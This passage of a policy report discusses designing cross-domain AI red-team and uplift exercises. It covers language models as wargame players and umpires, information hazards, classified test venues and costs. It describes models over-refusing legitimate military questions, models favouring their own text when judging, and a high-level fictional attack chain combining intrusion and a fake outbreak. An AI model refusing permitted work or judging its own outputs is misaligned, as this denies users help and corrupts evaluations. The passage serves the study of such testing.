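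The US military also planned a tournament of human players against an AI-controlled adversary, according to *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026). The language model Harper mentions is part of the tool for reviewing the games afterwards, so the tournament may provide little evidence about language models as opponents.

### What organisers gain

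The main benefit is being able to repeat a scenario. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), a wargaming practitioner's article, says organisers can now run a scenario thousands of times before any people play it. They could check whether the attack on the disease-monitoring service always stalls at the same handoff and, if it does, rewrite the scenario before specialists spend two days on it.

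More runs also make the results more precise. If an outcome occurs in 14 of 20 runs, its true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. If it occurs in 280 of 400, the range narrows to about 65–74%. But this is the rate for one model with one set of instructions, and no number of runs would show how often people would produce the same outcome.

Models can also provide a cheap response team for every group of attackers, or replace a specialist who is unavailable. In Snow Globe, a player with a lawyer's persona was more likely to mention legal compliance. In an uplift trial, though, organisers must not give the comparison teams a model to replace a missing epidemiologist, because those teams would then have the kind of help whose effect the trial is meant to measure.

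### Mild, uniform and unstable players

Models' answers can vary from run to run and still cover a narrow range. Payne's models behaved very differently with and without a deadline, yet never conceded anything. The literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) concludes that models resemble people on average but become more deterministic as they become more capable. If so, a more capable model could be a worse substitute for a varied population of attackers. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) argues that even a model that matched human decisions would not capture how strange people are, alone and in groups.

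Refusals can also distort a game. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) found that some models declined legitimate questions about military rules, apparently because of terms such as "hostile intent". Outright refusals were rare in the nuclear benchmark, but there the models were advising a government, and they may be less willing to plan how criminals would deceive the public. Organisers should count a refusal as a missing run, since counting it as a failed attack would make the defenders look better than they are.

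A model can also be too mild without refusing. In Solopova and colleagues' simulations, the models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, and showed little adversarial reasoning. Payne's models were too aggressive, so organisers can't correct for mildness by making every adversary a bit more aggressive.

### Models as umpires

If the same model plays the attackers and decides whether they succeed, it controls both their actions and the outcomes. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no exercise using language models should inform policy without a safety case that others can audit. Earlier research also found that models tend to prefer text they have written, so an AI system under test may favour its own rumours and should never judge them.

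In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how consistently models judge. He took 378 player actions from nine scripted games, kept the dice rolls fixed and had Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rule on each action more than once. In one case, the player rolled a 10. The rulebook required a 9 and gave a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. When Gemini was free to set its own standard, it required a 12 and gave no bonus, so the same action failed.

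A second ruling changed 3–6% of outcomes when the models could only adjust a difficulty set by the rulebook, and 14–16% when they set the difficulty themselves. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only eight because most of the changes cancelled out. Organisers who checked only the overall success rate would have missed most of the disagreement. Epstein measured consistency and did not try to establish which rulings were right.

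Inconsistent judging increases the number of teams an exercise needs. Suppose two rulings on the same handoff differ 15% of the time because each is wrong at random about 8% of the time. A true improvement from 50% to 80% at that handoff would then appear as 50% to 75%. By the formula for a single handoff, organisers would need about 55 teams in each group instead of 36 to detect it.

### Comparing human and model decisions

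Before relying on model players, organisers should run the same scenario with people and with models and compare how often each group makes each decision. Both need the same briefing, information and options. For example, 40 human teams and 200 model runs could each decide how the disease-monitoring service first responds to the rumour.

| First response | Human teams | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
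| Check with hospitals | 40% | 60% |
| Deny the rumour | 30% | 40% |
| Say nothing | 20% | 0% |
| Warn the public | 10% | 0% |

The gap between the columns, measured as half the sum of their differences, is (20 + 10 + 20 + 10) ÷ 2 = 30 percentage points. Samples of this size would differ by about 11 points on average even if people and models behaved identically, so the gap is real. The zeros matter most because they would make attackers look less dangerous against model responders than against people. Some human teams leave the rumour unanswered or frighten the public, and the model never does.

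Organisers should also compare whole sequences of decisions. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of risky choices could respond very differently to their opponents. They first tested whether the models understood the game, and found that a model could recall the rules but still lose track of the state of play. A model that fails such a test may match human choices by accident.

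Organisers can also change one fact and check whether people and models react in the same way. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, China's behaviour affected the choices of the experts and all three models, but the weapon crew's training affected only GPT-3.5's choices. Where human players are unavailable, organisers could compare models with historical decisions, as *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) does with territorial disputes from 1945 to 2015. That works for governments in a crisis, but there is no similar record of small groups that combine cyberattacks with false outbreaks. A successful check applies only to the model, role and scenario tested, so organisers should repeat it when they change any of these.

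### Roles for models now

| Role | Suitable now? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting injects and rehearsing the scenario | Yes | People check the drafts and results |
| Reporters and callers | Yes, with supervision | Same model and instructions for every team |
| Opponent or response team for practice | Yes | Nobody treats the outcome as a forecast |
| Human attackers or responders in a measurement | No | Reconsider after a comparison with people |
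| Umpire | As a second opinion | Written rules, a different model from the one under test, and a human decision |

Turn Zero supports the first and third uses. It says models can write injects and play "a decent (not perfect) Red cell", meaning the attacking side. This is one practitioner's experience, but mistakes in a rehearsal do little harm.

The restriction on attackers applies when the model stands in for people. If the threat model is an AI agent attacking alone, organisers don't need to show that the agent behaves like a person, because it is the attacker. They would still need human responders, or model responders that had passed the comparison, to find out whether anyone would stop the attack.

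## How can an exercise avoid creating dangerous knowledge, and where can it be held?

A joint exercise tests whether attackers can combine work from several domains, so every success produces a combined plan that somebody could misuse. Organisers can reduce this danger by splitting the work, inventing the target and destroying the plans after scoring, but each step makes the result less realistic or harder to check. A classified venue, such as a US national laboratory, lets specialists work with real threat information, but it keeps out novices, most foreign partners and almost anyone who might want to verify the result. The best compromise is probably to let the players attack a fictional target outside the classified system, use cleared specialists as judges, and publish the method and the success rates.

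### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone cause it. Four types matter here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard arises when singling out one of many known ideas shows attackers which is worth their time. A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate.

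Developers who test a model on virology mainly have to protect data, and a virologist can tell them which details to remove. A joint exercise also produces the other three types. Even if the organisers of the fictional attack on a disease-monitoring service deleted every forged record and post from their report, readers would still learn that an intrusion, a false outbreak and a market bet work well together. If the report added that most teams failed at the same handoff, attackers would know where to concentrate their effort. It would also help an attacker to know that the false outbreak convinced an experienced epidemiologist.

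### The mosaic effect

Intelligence agencies have long worried about harmless facts that become sensitive in combination. David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, examined this "mosaic theory" in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). Separate items of little or no use to whoever holds them can "take on added significance" together, because the combination shows how they are related, according to the definition reproduced in freegovinfo.info's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*. Judge Williams recounted in a court opinion that the FBI's director described in 1982 a bureau test of the idea, called Operation Mosaic, which concerned seemingly innocuous information that the government had released under the Freedom of Information Act.

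US classification rules contain a version of the theory. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the normal standard for classification and that the separate items do not reveal. For example, a health service may publish how it checks its figures, and newspapers may publish how they verify a story. A document that shows how to satisfy both checks with one set of false data reveals a relationship that neither publication does.

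The rule covers only information that the government owns, controls or has someone produce for it. If a developer runs a joint exercise privately, the resulting plan is therefore normally not classified at all, however dangerous it is. The developer has to protect it with contracts and its own computer security. (Nuclear weapons information is an exception.)

Critics accept the mosaic theory as a description but object to how governments use it. Jaffer draws this distinction in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) and notes that people usually offer the theory as an argument, typically in disputes over secrecy. According to the legal website Just Security, the government has relied on it more often when refusing requests for information since 11 September 2001. Pozen considers some of these uses unfalsifiable. An official can say of any document that an enemy may hold the missing pieces, and a judge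 who hasn't seen those pieces can hardly disagree.

The reply is that enemies do assemble public information. WNYC Studios, a radio producer, points out that the United States learns about its adversaries this way and that they can do the same. A judge reading one document may also miss a connection that would be obvious to an intelligence analyst. Pozen himself calls the theory essentially valid and wants courts to examine such claims more closely rather than reject them all.

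A joint exercise could partly settle the argument by testing a mosaic claim. Organisers could give teams the separate items, with or without an AI system, and see how many work out the connection. If hardly any team does, the items are probably safe to publish separately. If most teams do so without AI, classifying the compilation protects little. Secrecy is most useful when few people can make the connection themselves, and a capable model could make that rarer. GAO had a similar worry about the attack plans from its covert tests.

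### Success creates the hazard

In a single-domain test, evaluators can often stop before the dangerous part or replace it with something harmless. A joint exercise is meant to measure the connection between domains, so leaving that connection out would leave nothing to test.

The number of dangerous products depends on the design. In the earlier example, 40 teams in each group attempt a single handoff, and 50% succeed without the AI and 80% with it. The organisers would expect 20 + 32 = 52 usable pieces of work, none of them a complete attack. Comparing whole attacks, with about 125 teams in each group and success rates of 3% and 12%, would leave about 4 + 15 = 19 complete plans. A staged start is therefore safer as well as cheaper, although someone who stole work from all three handoffs could try to put it together.

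Failed plans need protection too. If a judge writes that a set of false data would have worked except for one implausible feature, an attacker who reads the comment learns what to correct. The best work, the judges' scores and the list of common mistakes are more dangerous together than anything a single team produced.

### Five safeguards

| Safeguard | How it reduces the hazard | What the exercise gives up |
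|---|---|---|
| Separated teams and a small joining group | Few people see the whole plan | Specialists can't adapt their work to each other |
| Surrogate tasks | Nobody makes the harmful product | Success at the substitute may not predict success at the real task |
| Fictional facts | The plan fits no real target | The AI system can't use its knowledge of real institutions |
| Scoring without keeping plans | Little remains for anyone to steal | Nobody can check the scores later |
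| Graded reporting | Readers get only the detail they need | Most readers have to trust the conclusion |

With separated teams, each group of specialists works in its own room and passes its product to two or three people who join the parts. With 12 specialists and three joiners, only three of the 15 players know the whole plan. But real attackers would talk to each other. The network specialist might mention that some records are easy to change, and the epidemiologist might then choose a different kind of outbreak. Separation prevents this exchange, so it probably makes attacks look harder than they are. It also leaves integration to the joiners, so the comparison between people with and without the AI system has to be made among them. If all the specialists and joiners used one shared AI account, its log would contain the whole plan, and the separate rooms would do little to keep the plan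 secret.

A surrogate task demands the same skill for a harmless purpose. For example, a team could alter the delay records of a fictional bus company so that a transport analyst believes them, instead of inventing an outbreak. Both tasks require the team to use access to a network to produce data that a specialist in another field would accept. But the model may be more accurate about buses than about disease, and its safeguards may block the outbreak task but allow the bus task. Organisers would have to run a few teams on both tasks, in a secure setting, to find out whether success at one predicts success at the other.

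Fictional facts are easier to combine with a realistic task. The organisers invent the country, the monitoring service, its software and the companies whose shares might fall. A real attacker could ask the AI system about a real service's history and past mistakes, but players have only what the organisers wrote, so the exercise may understate how much the system helps. Invented names also don't remove a template hazard. A method that relies on an assumption epidemiologists make everywhere would also work in a real country.

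Judges can score the work and then delete it. Deletion protects strongly against theft, but if a critic later suspects that the judges were too lenient, no one can look at the work again, and the developer can't use it to test a new safeguard. A less drastic option is to keep a small, encrypted random sample, with the key divided between two organisations and a fixed date for destroying the files.

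Graded reporting means writing different accounts for different readers. The public could get the design and the success rates, the developer could also learn which handoff the model helped with, and only a few officials would see the plans. The organisers have to write these versions together, because readers can combine them. If the public learns that one of three handoffs became much easier, and a month later the developer announces a new safeguard against forged health data, anyone can guess which handoff it was.

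Of these measures, fictional facts and a staged start seem the best basis for a first exercise, because they reduce the hazard without separating players who would normally cooperate. Separating them makes more sense when the scenario includes a biological or nuclear step.

### What a classified venue offers

A classified venue can recover some of the lost realism. Its specialists have government clearance to see secret information, and they can judge an attack against what they know of real weapons and groups. Its computers keep the plans off the public internet. Organisers can also base the attackers' profile on intelligence. Private organisers rarely have this, so their threat models rest mostly on public cases and guesswork.

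The best-documented example in AI testing is a pilot by Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after nuclear weapons. It began in April 2024 with red-teaming of Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether the model would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot continued until February 2025 and later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

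After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Because the NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations, the agency wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic then generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples the agency had supplied, ran the classifier on them and let the agency check the labels. This approach combined graded reporting with a surrogate task, and it produced a working safeguard without revealing what the red team had found.

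The test also shows that a surrogate can miss problems that appear in real use. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2% of the time overall. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying, while such conversations are rare in real use. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4% could still raise no false alarms on so few. On real conversations the classifier did raise false alarms, for instance when people discussed news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East. A second tool, which reviewed flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. Organisers who rely on surrogates should expect similar gaps and check at least some results against the real thing.

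In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study of how well a model could help people with tasks in a biological laboratory. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that scientists from three national laboratories share. The first project resembles an uplift test and the second is mainly meant to give scientists a useful tool, but both gave the laboratory and the company practice in handling a frontier model together.

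This work shows that a developer and a secretive agency can cooperate, which was far from obvious in 2023. But all of it stays within nuclear science or biology, and neither project tests a handoff between domains.

### TRAINS and the government's testing centre

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce has the membership best suited to a joint exercise. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it in November 2024. The founding members were the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, including the NSA and CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. Ten national laboratories joined through the Department of Energy, including Pacific Northwest (PNNL (2024)). The taskforce covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities,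 and its stated tasks include joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

TRAINS could find judges for most handoffs in a biological, cyber or infrastructure scenario. It would need outside help with the disease-monitoring case because its founding members did not include the Treasury or an agency that specialises in public influence. NIST's announcement also does not specify whether "joint" exercises would combine domains in one scenario or have several agencies test their own domains side by side.

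The government's AI testing centre chairs the taskforce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It first made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, MeriTalk reports. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. A joint exercise would need both to measure a model's capabilities rather than its refusals.

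Since then the centre's position has become less certain. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In October the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By 8 November the centre still had no permanent leader, and critics feared that politics or the technology industry might influence its findings. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) also reports the view that being closer to the president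 could bring the centre more prominence and money.

Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through partners. At the end of October the company Scale AI published DualChem, the first product of its partnership with the centre. DualChem is another single-domain benchmark, meant to help government agencies judge the risk from AI models in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

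The main classified tests have gone to a different agency. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, calls for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The administration finished designing the tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

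This process would suit the first task in the fictional attack but none of the handoffs. Thirty days is also very short for a joint exercise, so organisers would need the scenario, the judges and dozens of teams ready before the model arrived, and would probably have time for only one handoff.

### Obstacles inside classified venues

Under the classification rules, a person needs both a clearance and a reason to see each piece of information, and the Department of Energy issues its own clearances for nuclear weapons work. A nuclear physicist may therefore have no access to intelligence about hackers, and an analyst who studies hackers may have no access to weapon designs. Few people can see the material from every domain in a complex scenario. If organisers choose the joining group from those few, they select for clearances and long government service, which real attackers don't have.

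The problem is worse for threat models about novices, who have no clearance and can't get one in time. The comparison teams are also supposed to have internet search, but secure rooms normally exclude the open internet. Both problems largely disappear if only the judging is secret. The players work outside the secure room, against a fictional service, and cleared specialists can then compare the finished products with real cases without telling the players anything.

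Nuclear information raises a special difficulty because US law treats it as secret from the moment it is created. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a description of how to design a nuclear weapon is restricted even if a private citizen, or presumably an AI system, produced it from public sources. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government obtained a court order against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb by a writer who had no clearance. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, which shows that legal secrecy can't stop other people from compiling the same facts.

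An AI developer's staff may be unable to learn whether their model's answer about nuclear weapons design is correct, because a cleared scientist who confirmed it would be revealing a secret. The Nth Country Experiment avoided this problem by keeping everything inside a weapons laboratory. Unless the organisers of a joint scenario have a similar host, they should leave nuclear weapons design out. They can still study how AI helps people connect domains without it.

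Companies also need to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. If the government holds a copy on its own secure computers, the developer has to trust the government's guards and staff, but the developer's own systems may record classified questions if the weights stay there. The executive order promises to protect confidential information and intellectual property, and to guard against theft by insiders, but it doesn't say which side should hold the weights. The most practical answer seems to be to run the model on secure computers that both sides approve, with no way to copy the weights out.

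Foreign partners are harder to include. Each government issues its own clearances, and the United States shares nuclear weapons information only under special agreements, such as the one it has had with the UK since 1958. These rules would exclude people an exercise could use, including most of the specialists behind Locked Shields. Allies could still run an unclassified version with fictional facts, using their own players, and compare the success rates.

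### Results that outsiders can't check

The new US testing programme shows how little the public may learn. At the August announcement, a White House official didn't detail what measures the government would use or how it would report results. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director didn't name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the government had not published the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key papers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

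Secrecy about the test questions is easy to defend, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn from them. It is much harder to justify keeping the public from knowing who took part or what kinds of results the government will report.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and restrictions on outside work prevent them from relying on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

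The proposal would fix part of the problem, because these centres could find a badly designed task or a miscalculated success rate and have no obvious interest in whether a particular model passes. But the Defense Department pays for much of their work, so they are more independent of the developers than of the government. A joint exercise could add a second check by having judges from another agency score a random sample of the products without seeing the first scores.

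### Publication or secrecy

One reason to publish the results of a joint exercise is that outside readers may notice mistakes that all the organisers missed. The organisers make many debatable choices, from the attackers' profile to the standard for usable data. Other developers can also use the results, since a weakness at one handoff may affect several models. The ABC News article makes a comparison with car safety, where US regulators crash cars, publish the data and set standards. When results stay secret, as with recent National Level Exercises, the public can't tell whether the same failure keeps coming back.

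Unlike crash data, the findings of an exercise could help an attacker, which makes the case for secrecy strong. Attackers can use a published method the same day, while a health service may need months to change how it checks its figures, and organisers can't withdraw a method once it is public. They may also fail to notice that two paragraphs in their report, each harmless on its own, reveal something dangerous when combined (the mosaic effect).

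Secrecy about an exercise's details is more useful before the developer releases the model. At that stage, withholding the details for a while does little harm and gives everyone time to prepare. Once the public can use the model, attackers can look for the same handoff themselves, and secrecy mostly delays the defenders.

| Result | Who should get it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario type, attacker profile, rules and scoring method | Public | Before the exercise, unless it would warn the players |
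| Number of teams and success rates with and without the AI | Public | Soon after the exercise |
| Which handoff became easier, and why | Developer and affected defenders | At once, with publication after a fix or on a fixed date |
| Attackers' products and judges' comments | A few judges and auditors | Until the agreed date of destruction |

A statistician given the first two rows could check whether 32 successes in 40 against 20 in 40 supports the organisers' conclusion. She couldn't tell whether the judges had accepted data that no competent epidemiologist would believe, so she would have to rely on the second set of judges for that. The fixed date in the third row matters because a developer could otherwise keep an embarrassing result secret by never finishing the repair. Someone other than the developer should therefore set the date, preferably before the first team starts.

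## What do these exercises cost, and can they be repeated?

Published costs range from about £210,000 for a laboratory trial to more than $21 million for TOPOFF 3. A joint exercise that tests one handoff would cost roughly $1.9 million in players' time alone, and one that tests a whole attack chain about $6.1 million. Finding the people and the time may be harder than finding the money. Organisers would need hundreds of specialists and perhaps a year to prepare, while developers release new models every few months. The most practical approach is to test single handoffs often and only rarely run the whole chain.

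### What TOPOFF 3 cost and who paid

The federal office that ran TOPOFF 3 had spent $21,487,631 by July 2005, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General. The full-scale exercise accounted for $13.1 million of this. Most of the rest paid for seminars, conferences, smaller exercises, the mock television network ($2.5 million) and computer systems ($1 million). Relias Media's *TOPOFF exercise includes chemicals, airborne plague* puts the cost at about $16 million for 10,000 participants from more than 275 organisations. The Inspector General's itemised total is more reliable, because the Relias figure dates from when officials were still analysing the results and may be an early estimate or cover only part of the programme.

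Neither figure includes what the other participants spent. Connecticut used about $1 million in federal grants that could have paid for its own exercises, and its staff contributed 15,000 hours, worth roughly another $1 million. New Jersey spent $937,264 from security grants, $500,000 from health grants and about $450,000 on salaries. FEMA estimated its costs at $500,000, and the Department of Veterans Affairs estimated $18,500. With the sponsor's spending, the total comes to nearly $26 million. The true total was higher, because the inspectors asked at least five federal agencies for estimates and only two provided them, and because local governments and private companies had costs too.

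Federal agencies had to pay from their ordinary budgets, and some planners thought this made them commit less to the exercise. In a joint AI exercise, an agency that holds back might employ the only specialists available for one side of a handoff.

Even a large grant doesn't meet all of an exercise's needs. American City & County's *Drill tests response to terrorism* reports that Portsmouth, a city of 25,000 people, received $983,000 in federal money to take part in the TOPOFF 2000 terrorism drill. Its fire chief still had to arrange help from more than 40 sources in three states and find other crews to cover for his own.

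TOPOFF's sponsor also lacked the staff to run the exercise without one contractor, which had worked on the series since TOPOFF 2. The inspectors warned that valuable knowledge would be lost if the contractor left. In an AI assessment, a new contractor might also judge handoffs differently, which would make the results hard to compare with earlier ones.

### What uplift trials cost

Active Site's trial, which gave novices laboratory tasks, cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. This figure comes from a post by one of the people who ran the trial, published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four people worked on the trial for over a year. The writer compares its cost with that of two biology benchmarks, estimated at $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and argues that the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of talented staff, especially people who can run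 the operations. That is plausible, but the writer had already found the money for a trial and may therefore underestimate the problem of cost.

UK government contracts give some other prices. DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024), a notice from the UK's science and technology department, records a payment of £210,281 for a laboratory trial in biology that would compare people helped by internet search, a language model or a human expert. DSIT also paid RAND Europe £692,955 for a series of cyber uplift studies (DSIT, 2025).

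| Exercise or study | People | Time | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPOFF 3 | About 10,000 participants | Nearly two years of planning | $21.5 million for the sponsor |
| Cyber Shield 2026 | More than 1,000 participants, 300 support staff | More than a year of planning | – |
| Active Site trial | 153 participants, four organisers | More than a year in total | $1.9 million |
| UK biology trial | – | – | £210,281 |
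| UK cyber studies | – | Nine-month contract | £692,955 |

A larger contract, worth £5 million, provides participants and a platform for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people. DSIT (2025) expected the uplift studies to average 200 participants, each working for about four hours. Recruiting hundreds of people for an afternoon is evidently affordable, but a joint exercise may need specialists for a week.

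### An illustrative budget

If each team has four specialists who work 40 hours each at $150 an hour, one team costs 4 × 40 × $150 = $24,000.

| Test | Teams | Players | Cost of players' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One handoff | 2 × 39 | 312 | $1.9 million |
| Whole attack chain | 2 × 128 | 1,024 | $6.1 million |

The team counts give 80% power to detect a rise from 50% to 80% at one handoff, or from 3% to 12% for the whole chain. The whole-chain budget is optimistic because it allows the same 40 hours for seven steps as for one. If teams needed 120 hours, their time would cost $18.4 million.

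The budget also leaves out everyone except the attackers. Four organisers working 2,000 hours each at the same rate would add $1.2 million. Two judges each spending three hours on every team's work would add about $70,000 in the one-handoff test, bringing its total to roughly $3.1 million. That total excludes the copy of the monitoring service's network, a pilot, the venue, travel, security, use of the AI model and replacements for players who drop out.

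Reducing the hours is the easiest way to save money. If a team could turn the false outbreak data into a public story in one eight-hour day, the players' time for that handoff would cost about $370,000. Using fewer teams would also save money, but it would reduce statistical power.

Finding the players may be harder than paying them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies, including one with 15 red-team cells, one with 30 experts and one with 57 novices. Even the one-handoff test would need 312 specialists. The whole chain would need about as many players as take part in Cyber Shield, the US National Guard's annual cyber exercise. Ramirez-Rodriguez reports in *Cyber Shield 2026 Validates Guard Cyber Readiness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) that more than 800 of those participants were military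 personnel. Organisers of an AI exercise would have no comparable workforce to draw on.

### Who might pay for a joint exercise

METR suggests that AI companies could pool their contributions or that government AI safety institutes could run the trials. Pooling would make it harder for any one developer to influence the result. There is a recent precedent for combining public and private money, though for a different purpose. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments to strengthen British defences against biological threats.

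Public buyers often pay for work on one domain at a time. The EU's AI Office divided a €9.08 million tender into six lots, five of which cover separate risks, including cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). The research organisation FAR.AI leads the group that won the CBRN lot, where the work includes threat models, benchmarks and assessments of AI models (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). Under such contracts, it isn't obvious who would pay to test a scenario that moves from a network intrusion to a rumour campaign. A buyer could solve this by reserving part of the money for work that two suppliers must do together.

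### Why few people know two domains well

Few people are expert in two fields, because specialists train for years in one and their employers mostly reward them for going deeper into it. Suppose a country has 30 million workers, of whom 30,000 can break into a protected network and 3,000 can analyse outbreak data expertly. If the two skills were unrelated, only about three people would have both. The real number would be higher, since some people protect hospital networks or move between fields, but organisers still couldn't find enough of them to fill dozens of teams.

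The players in a joint exercise don't need to know both domains. People who do would be more useful as designers, because they can tell whether a handoff is realistic and what the receiver needs. If organisers can't find such a person, two specialists, one from each domain, can write the standard together, though this takes longer and they may misunderstand each other.

### Splitting the exercise between specialist teams

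*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes to an AI system, and proposes a way to test it that doesn't require anyone to be expert in both cybersecurity and machine learning. An attacker who wants to make such changes typically has to get into the developer's infrastructure and then tamper with the model's development. Traditional cyber red teams usually know little about attacking models, and machine-learning specialists may lack the skills of a state's hackers.

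Banerjee and Aarne therefore propose two kinds of exercise. In one, US intelligence teams would test whether they could get into a developer's infrastructure. In the other, security companies would assume they already had some access and try to alter a model on an isolated test system. The security companies would have every advantage in the first rounds, such as full access and knowledge of the defences, and fewer in later rounds. The programme would start with one or two volunteer developers, add two or three in its second year and could become compulsory for some developers by the third.

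Testing the break-in and the machine-learning work separately is a sensible way to find weaknesses, because a developer should close a route into its systems even if the intruders wouldn't know what to do next. But separate tests leave out the handoff between the two stages. The machine-learning team starts with access that the organisers chose, which may differ from the access a real intruder would obtain.

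Suppose the infrastructure teams get in 60% of the time, and the machine-learning teams that start with full access succeed 70% of the time. If only a third of the intrusions give attackers the access they need for the second phase, 14% of complete attacks would succeed, rather than the 42% suggested by multiplying the two rates. An AI system might help intruders recognise and obtain the right kind of access, but neither exercise would reveal this.

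Organisers could restore the handoff with a third, smaller exercise. Network specialists would start with the access that the infrastructure teams had actually gained and prepare what a machine-learning specialist needs. Half of these network specialists would have access to the AI system. The machine-learning specialists would receive the prepared work, so the exercise still wouldn't require anyone who knows both fields.

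### Planning time and new models

Planning for TOPOFF 3 began nearly two years before the exercise, about 70 days after TOPOFF 2 ended. According to METR, AI developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models appeared while Active Site was running its trial, and Anthropic tested three versions of Claude Mythos between June and November 2026. If organisers design an exercise around one model, that model will probably be out of date by the time they publish the result.

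Organizers can do most of the work before they know which model they will test, because the target, attacker profile, judges' instructions and contracts don't depend on the model. METR points out that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. This is less true of a joint exercise, where a third group of 39 teams would cost another $936,000 in players' time.

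A finding that a model gave attackers no help can go out of date quickly. A finding of substantial help lasts longer, because a newer model would probably help too unless its safeguards were better. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the records of the Active Site trial. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the laboratory work. The original coding counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having requested the right ones. According to their notebooks, though, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, 12 succeeded.

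The reanalysis suggests that wrong advice caused some of the trial failures that might seem to come from poor laboratory skills. It also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the 2025 models made. That doesn't show that novices would now succeed, since they would still have to do the laboratory work.

Organisers of a joint exercise could save the players' questions to the AI system and put them to each new model, which would be much cheaper than recruiting new teams. The organisers would have to protect the questions as carefully as the finished plans.

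### Why the same scenario is hard to repeat

Players who have already attacked the disease-monitoring service know which data its epidemiologists accept, so they would probably do better the second time with a newer model, even if it were no more useful than the old one. New players avoid this problem but use up the supply of specialists. If 1,000 specialists were willing to take part, three one-handoff tests would involve nearly all of them.

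A model may also learn the scenario. If its training data include an after-action report or logs from earlier sessions, it could give players a solution from memory, and its score would overstate how well it could help with a new attack. The organisers should therefore keep the detailed materials off the internet, and their contract with the developer should forbid training on the logs.

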